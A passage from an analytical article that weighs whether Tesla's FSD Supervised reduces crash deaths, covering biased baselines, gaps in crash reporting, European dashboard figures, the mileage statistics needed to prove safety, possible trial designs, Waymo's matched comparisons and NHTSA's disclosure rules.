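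Tesla has changed its manual baseline before. From 2018 it published quarterly crash rates for Autopilot, and at first gave separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. In January 2023 it replaced the two manual rates with one and revised its past reports. Goodall (2024) compared the old and new numbers in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. For the first quarter of 2020, the manual rates had been 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without them. The new combined rate was 61.3.

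For the average to be that high, Teslas would have had to drive about six times as far without the features as with them. But automatic emergency braking is on at the start of every drive, and few people turn it off. The revision also increased Autopilot's apparent advantage in that quarter to threefold, from about twofold against cars with the features. Goodall could not determine the reason. He has worked as a paid expert for plaintiffs suing Tesla, but anyone can check his arithmetic against archived copies of the reports.

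### Crashes that Tesla may miss

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system was in use. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

The five-second rule favors FSD, but perhaps not by much. In NHTSA's Autopilot review, most of the closely studied crashes that followed an accidental override happened within five seconds of it. If FSD crashes are similar, the rule counts most of those that follow an accidental override. It also counts some crashes that the driver caused after taking over.

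A crash can be violent enough to destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. The missing data makes Teslas look safer than other vehicles, whose crashes enter the federal data through the police. It has less effect on the comparison between FSD and manual Teslas, because both groups lose data in the same way. The missing crashes could still be a large share of the fatal ones.

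Collisions with pedestrians are a bigger gap in the data. If no airbag deploys, Tesla records even a minor collision only when the car's speed changes by at least about 5 mph almost instantly. A two-ton car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 40 mph slows by only about 1.5 mph, so the pedestrian could die without the car recording a collision of either kind. Tesla acknowledges that some fatal crashes don't set off airbags. Pedestrians and cyclists account for about a fifth of US road deaths, but the collision figures show almost nothing about whether FSD hits more or fewer of them.

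Outsiders can't fill these gaps from government records. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 16 June, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require companies to disclose how many miles their systems drive. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. They also complained that Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential. They asked NHTSA to say by 6 July whether it had ever checked Tesla's safety claims. When Reuters asked about those claims, the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

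An analysis by the newsletter Motorhead shows why crash counts need to be compared with miles driven. It reports that NHTSA's data include 414 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments away from highways in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. But FSD was also covering more miles, and the share of them away from highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. This shift to more difficult roads would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not got worse.

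### The European figures

Tesla also compared FSD with manual driving in the first five European countries to allow it. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reported the crash counts, and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gave the distances. They cover 10 April to 24 August 2026:

| Type of road | FSD: collisions and distance | Manual: collisions and distance | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
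| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 |

The manual cars had active safety features, but FSD again covered a larger share of its distance on highways. Adjusting for that, as with the American data, gives about 41 expected collisions, compared with the 12 that occurred. This reduces FSD's advantage from 4.1-fold to 3.4-fold.

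The adjusted figure is based on only 12 collisions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.9-fold to 6.5-fold. The European result is therefore compatible with the twofold American one and is not good evidence that the system works better in Europe.

The earlier European announcements show how unstable these ratios are. In June the ratio for the Netherlands was 3.5, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026). By late July it was 5.2 for all five countries. FSD had by then driven 41.9 million kilometers on highways without a collision, but it had three collisions in the next 23.6 million kilometers.

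The European figures have most of the same weaknesses as the American ones. They don't adjust for weather or time of day, and they include no winter driving. Only cars with Hardware 4 can use FSD in these countries, and the first customers to try it may have been especially attentive.

Tesla's European test fleet adds little evidence about crashes. Its trained drivers covered about a million miles with FSD without a collision attributable to the system, but the same program recorded nearly two million miles of manual driving without a collision. Ordinary Tesla owners in Europe have only about 1.2 collisions per million miles, including minor ones, so having none in a million miles would be unremarkable even without FSD.

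The fleet's tests on fixed routes in six cities are better evidence of how the software itself performs. The test drivers had to intervene at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights, or about one in 40, and at 191 of 2,707 stop signs. Tesla classified none of these failures as safety-critical, and some may have been harmless. The interventions still show how much the collision figures depend on the supervising driver, and a less attentive driver could have a much worse record with the same software.

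### What the crash figures imply about deaths

The dashboard reports near misses instead of deaths. Automatic emergency braking activated 73% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, and drivers also braked and swerved hard less often. Tesla's argument that fewer emergencies mean fewer crashes is reasonable in general, but the link seems weak in its own data. Emergency braking fell the most on local streets, where major collisions fell the least. Software that drives smoothly will do well on these measures whether or not it detects a stationary truck.

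Major collisions are a better guide, and they make a high death rate for FSD less likely. Manually driven Teslas had about 51 per 100 million miles. If their fatality rate is the sober rate of 0.78, one person dies for every 65 major collisions. FSD had 20 major collisions per 100 million miles. For its fatality rate to be 1.0, like the hypothetical system's, one person would have to die for every 20 major collisions, which would make them more than three times as deadly as those in manually driven Teslas.

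Major collisions with FSD may well be somewhat deadlier than those in manual driving. Highways accounted for 37% of the major collisions with FSD but 19% of those in manual driving, and highway crashes usually happen at higher speeds. Drivers who have stopped paying attention may also fail to brake, as in many of the Autopilot crashes. A threefold difference in deadliness would be large, but pedestrian deaths could also raise the fatality rate without adding to the number of major collisions.

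Even with a published death count, a fatality rate well below 1.10 would not show that FSD had saved anyone. The rate could be that low because mostly sober people use the system.

Koopman concluded in November 2025 that nothing useful about safety could be learned from Tesla's report. That is fair for the comparison with the average American vehicle, but too harsh for the data Tesla has released since. FSD could have doubled the number of airbag crashes only if its users were so careful, or their trips so easy, that they would crash just a quarter as often as other Tesla drivers when driving manually on the same types of road. A large increase in airbag crashes is therefore unlikely, and a moderate reduction is plausible but unproven. The figures are not enough to establish whether FSD increases or reduces deaths.

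## What accident data could settle the question

### How many miles a test needs

Road deaths are so rare that even a dangerous system can go hundreds of millions of miles without one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far an automated vehicle would have to drive to show that it is safe. It begins with the easiest case, in which the vehicle never kills anyone.

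If a system had the average rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, its chance of driving n hundred million miles without a death would be about e^(−1.10n), which falls to 5% when n is 2.72. So 272 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a system is no more dangerous than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock got 275 million miles using the slightly lower 2013 rate. The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the minimum to 291 million miles.

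Few systems would pass this test. The hypothetical system, with a rate of 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, is slightly safer than the average driver, but it would have only a 7% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles.

A more realistic test allows for deaths and asks whether the system's rate differs from the human one. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

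n = s × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (s − h))²

Here s is the system's true fatality rate, h is the human rate, and n is again in hundreds of millions of miles. The 1.645 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. The reference rates give these distances:

| Comparison | Difference in rates | Miles needed | Deaths expected |
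| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System (1.0) and sober driving (0.78) | 0.22 | 13 billion | 130 |
| System (1.0) and average driving (1.10) | 0.10 | 62 billion | 620 |

Halving the difference between two accident rates quadruples the distance that must be driven to detect it. Researchers could therefore show that the hypothetical system is worse than a sober driver long before they could show that it is better than the average one.

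Both distances are minimums, because the formula treats the human rate as known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and that human driving keeps changing. The first comparison would take 21 billion miles if the sober rate is really 0.83, and the second would take about 250 billion if the average rate falls to 1.05.

The formula also uses a normal distribution, as RAND and others did. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For example, the formula implies that a system with 80% fewer deaths than the average driver needs 176 million miles, which can't be right, because even a system with no deaths needs 272 million. The problem matters much less in the table, where both comparisons involve more than 100 deaths.

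Tesla's customers may already have driven far enough for the first comparison, provided that every death is counted. They passed 14 billion miles with FSD Supervised on 27 August 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, and the last billion took 24 days. At that pace they would reach 62 billion in late 2029. Over 14 billion miles, a rate of 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles would produce about 140 deaths, and a rate of 0.78 about 109.

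That total combines miles driven on several years of software versions, though, and the early versions may have been much worse than the current one. At the current pace, a version in use for six months covers fewer than 8 billion miles, too few for either comparison.

### Why more miles don't correct a biased comparison

A longer record reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people and trips being compared. Suppose a system has a fatality rate of 0.7, and the people who use it would have had a rate of 0.6 if they had driven the same trips themselves. The system would raise deaths on those trips by 17%, but an analyst who compared it with the sober rate of 0.78 would find it 10% safer.

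After 14 billion miles, the analyst's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.84, which would not settle the question. After 140 billion miles, it would run from 0.66 to 0.74. The analyst could then be almost certain that the system has a lower rate than sober drivers in general, and might wrongly conclude that it saves lives.

### What injuries and airbag crashes can stand in for

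Researchers can get answers much sooner by counting less serious outcomes. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. To show a 20% improvement over human drivers, researchers need 11 billion miles of driving if they count deaths, 161 million if they count injuries and 65 million if they count all reported crashes.

This shortcut works only if the system changes deaths by about the same proportion as the outcome researchers count. A system that prevents minor crashes but causes severe ones can reduce total crashes and still increase deaths. In the following illustration, one in 2,000 low-speed crashes kills someone, compared with one in 43 high-speed crashes. All figures are per 100 million miles.

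| | Low-speed crashes | High-speed crashes | All crashes | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober driver | 160 | 30 | 190 | 0.78 |
| Hypothetical system | 80 | 41 | 121 | 1.0 |

Crashes fall by 36% while deaths rise by 28%. Partial automation could plausibly produce this pattern, because a system that follows slow traffic well may still fail to brake for a stopped car when travelling at 70 mph, as BlueCruise did in Philadelphia.

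Airbag deployments are a better substitute for deaths than total crashes are, because they usually require a hard impact. They still miss most collisions with pedestrians, so researchers would have to add pedestrian injuries from police or hospital records. Researchers could also count each type of crash separately and multiply each count by the average number of deaths per crash of that type. That assumes a given type of crash is equally deadly with the system on, which may be wrong if inattentive drivers brake later. Data on speed at impact would help check this.

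### Study designs that would reduce the bias

The most convincing study would be a randomized trial. A carmaker could take a large group of owners who want the system, switch it on for a randomly chosen half and make the other half wait a year. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average in their drivers, cars, roads and weather, and in factors that nobody has recorded. The trial would not require Tesla to separate its data by weather, traffic or time of day, which it can't fully do with its fleet data.

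The trial would have to compare all driving by the two groups, not just the miles with the system on, because drivers' choices about when to use it would otherwise bias the result again. Counting deaths per car as well as per mile would show whether the system leads people to drive more.

Including all driving makes the effect harder to detect. If owners use the hypothetical system for 40% of their miles and drive sober for the rest, its 28% higher death rate raises their overall rate by only 11%. Detecting that increase from deaths would take about 130 billion miles in each group, or 11 million cars driving 12,000 miles each. Airbag crashes are more common than deaths, at about 51 per 100 million miles in manually driven Teslas. If those crashes also rose by 11%, a year of data from about 170,000 cars in each group would be enough to detect the change.

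A large carmaker could do that, but it would still be uncertain how closely airbag crashes track deaths. The result would also apply only to the kind of people who took part, and a one-year trial could miss a slower decline in drivers' attention.

A trial might seem unethical because it withholds a possible safety benefit from half the owners, or exposes the other half to a possible danger. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Schneier, contrasts two such arguments about driverless cars. A neurosurgeon compares the cars to a treatment so effective that researchers end its trial early and give it to everyone. A co-writer of *Driving Intelligence*, a book on automated vehicles, replies in effect that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted.

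Medical researchers judge a treatment by comparing deaths in the treated group with deaths in a control group, because some of the treated patients would have died anyway. As long as nobody knows whether partial automation saves lives, a trial of it wouldn't clearly disadvantage either group, and the organizers could stop early if a large difference appeared.

The company could instead switch the feature on and off in the same car for randomly chosen weeks. Comparing each driver with themselves would remove the effect of lasting differences between people. But habits carry over from one week to the next. Someone who has got out of practice while using the system may drive worse in the weeks without it, which would make the system look better than it is.

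Staged releases are easier to arrange. A company could introduce the feature in one region at a time and compare the change in crashes there with the change in regions that don't have it yet. This accounts for lasting differences between regions, such as better roads, and national trends, such as safer new cars. It doesn't account for local events that coincide with the release, such as a police campaign against drunk driving. Choosing the order of the regions randomly would reduce the risk that such events distort the comparison.

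European countries that recognized the Dutch approval did so at different times, which creates a rough version of this design. But their governments chose when to join, and Europeans had driven only 102 million kilometers with the system by late August. At the US death rate, only about 0.7 deaths would be expected over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach to regulation in 2016, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in. A small test fleet would take too long to drive enough miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the minimum distance, while 10,000 would need six weeks. She concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". A staged release lets regulators learn from wider use before everyone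 has the system.

Carmakers could also use data they already collect to compare the same driver on the same stretch of road with the system on and off. This would remove the advantage the system gets from careful owners, new cars or easy roads, but not the effect of drivers' reasons for switching it on that day. The system would look more dangerous than it is if drivers use it when they are tired, and safer than it is if they take over in heavy rain. Counting each crash under the mode in use at the start of the stretch would at least stop last-second takeovers from moving the system's crashes into the manual group.

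Finally, researchers could count every death in crashes involving equipped cars, whether or not the system was on. They would not have to decide who was responsible in cases like the crash in Katy. The count would also include deaths in crashes that destroy the car's transmitter and any deaths caused by drivers getting out of practice.

This count doesn't correct for differences between people who buy equipped cars and people who don't. Like the insurance studies, it is also likely to miss an effect when drivers seldom use the system, and FSD accounted for only about 7% of Tesla miles in 2025. The count would therefore be much more useful as the outcome of a randomized trial than on its own.

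### Waymo's matched comparisons

No carmaker has published a trial like this, but Waymo's record shows how much can be learned without one by using a better baseline. The company matches its human baseline by city, road type and crash severity. Over more than 220 million miles without a human driver, it reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than that baseline and 93% fewer with pedestrian injuries, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Airbag data mostly miss pedestrian injuries.

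IIHS independently checked Waymo's crash record in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found the 81% reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier. Its researchers first had to discard about a quarter of the crashes Waymo reported because they were duplicates, happened off public roads, or were too minor for a human driver to have reported to the police.

IIHS estimates that about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, which would make the true human rate about 1.5 times the reported one. If the 81% reduction already includes that correction, leaving it out would lower the reduction to about 72%. If it doesn't, adding it would raise the reduction to about 87%. Waymo's advantage is large either way, but an error of that size could reverse the result for a system that is only 9% safer than the average driver.

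Waymo's comparisons have other weaknesses. The human baseline includes drunk drivers and older cars, and a good average can hide poor behavior around school buses. The record is still too short to show much about deaths alone. At the average US rate, 220 million miles would produce 2.4 deaths, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of the 272-million-mile minimum. However, the large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely.

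These results can't be carried over to partial automation. Waymo's cars drive the whole trip, so no driver can take over the difficult parts and leave the software with the easy ones. Waymo also decides where its cars operate, so researchers can compare them with human driving in the same places. With FSD Supervised, the owner decides from minute to minute whether to use the system. Even if researchers matched every street, they could still be comparing a rested owner on a sunny commute with an average that includes drunk drivers at night.

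Waymo's low crash rate is also no evidence of how well people supervise a different company's software. But the same method would be useful for partial automation if carmakers disclosed enough about who uses their systems, where and when.

### What companies have to disclose now

Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated and assisted driving. For partial automation, the requirement covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed a tow. This window includes most crashes in which the driver took over at the last second, but it also includes crashes in which the system played no part.

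The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA describes it as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, according to the letter published by Senator Markey's office. It serves that purpose reasonably well, since a cluster of similar crashes can justify an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* calculates that Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the industry's reports on partial automation, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla owners probably also drive the most miles with partial automation, so this share doesn't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous. The reports do little to settle the question because Tesla redacts nearly every description of what happened, along with the software version and whether the system was supposed to operate on that road. General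 Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

Tesla argues that disclosure would cause it financial harm. That may be a reason to protect technical details, but it is a weak reason to hide the software version, because outsiders need it to tell whether an update made the system safer.

Electrek has worked around some of the redactions by matching the city, vehicle and time in Tesla's reports to local news stories. By 15 October 2026 it had linked nine fatal crashes to reports that driver assistance was engaged. The original news coverage had mentioned neither Autopilot nor FSD. Coverage of a crash that killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, hadn't identified the car as a Tesla. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from an ongoing investigation.

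In two of the nine, one in Lake Mary, Florida, and one in Mesa, Arizona, a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla driver. Tesla says FSD slows the car to a stop if a driver ignores its warnings for long enough, so the drivers may have been asleep or ill. Or the software may have stopped the cars for no good reason. With the redactions, the public reports don't contain enough information to tell.

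These findings show that police reports and news coverage can miss the use of partial automation, but they don't provide a fatality rate. The nine crashes are only those that journalists could match, and some may have involved Autopilot instead of FSD. Dividing them by 14 billion miles would make FSD look implausibly safe.

Late reports are another problem. NHTSA (2025) is auditing Tesla's compliance because it found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. A regulator that learns of crashes so late may leave a dangerous software version in use too long.

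The senators who wrote to NHTSA want companies to disclose mileage, the number of vehicles in use, road types and driving conditions. Senator Markey's office (2026) says a bill he introduced in January would require mileage reports for autonomous vehicles, but that wording might not cover partial automation. Waymo already discloses its mileage voluntarily and supports stronger reporting rules. Mileage by road type and time of day would allow much better comparisons, although it wouldn't show whether the people using the system were sober.

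European regulators receive more data from Tesla but publish little of it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW gets monthly safety data on FSD Supervised and that its approval file is sealed.

Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB. ETSC warned in June that it is unclear who would lead an independent technical investigation after a fatal crash in a country that has recognized the Dutch approval, or whether other countries would hear about it. ETSC wants authorities to investigate these crashes as they do aviation accidents, because a fault in one car's software may be present in thousands of others.
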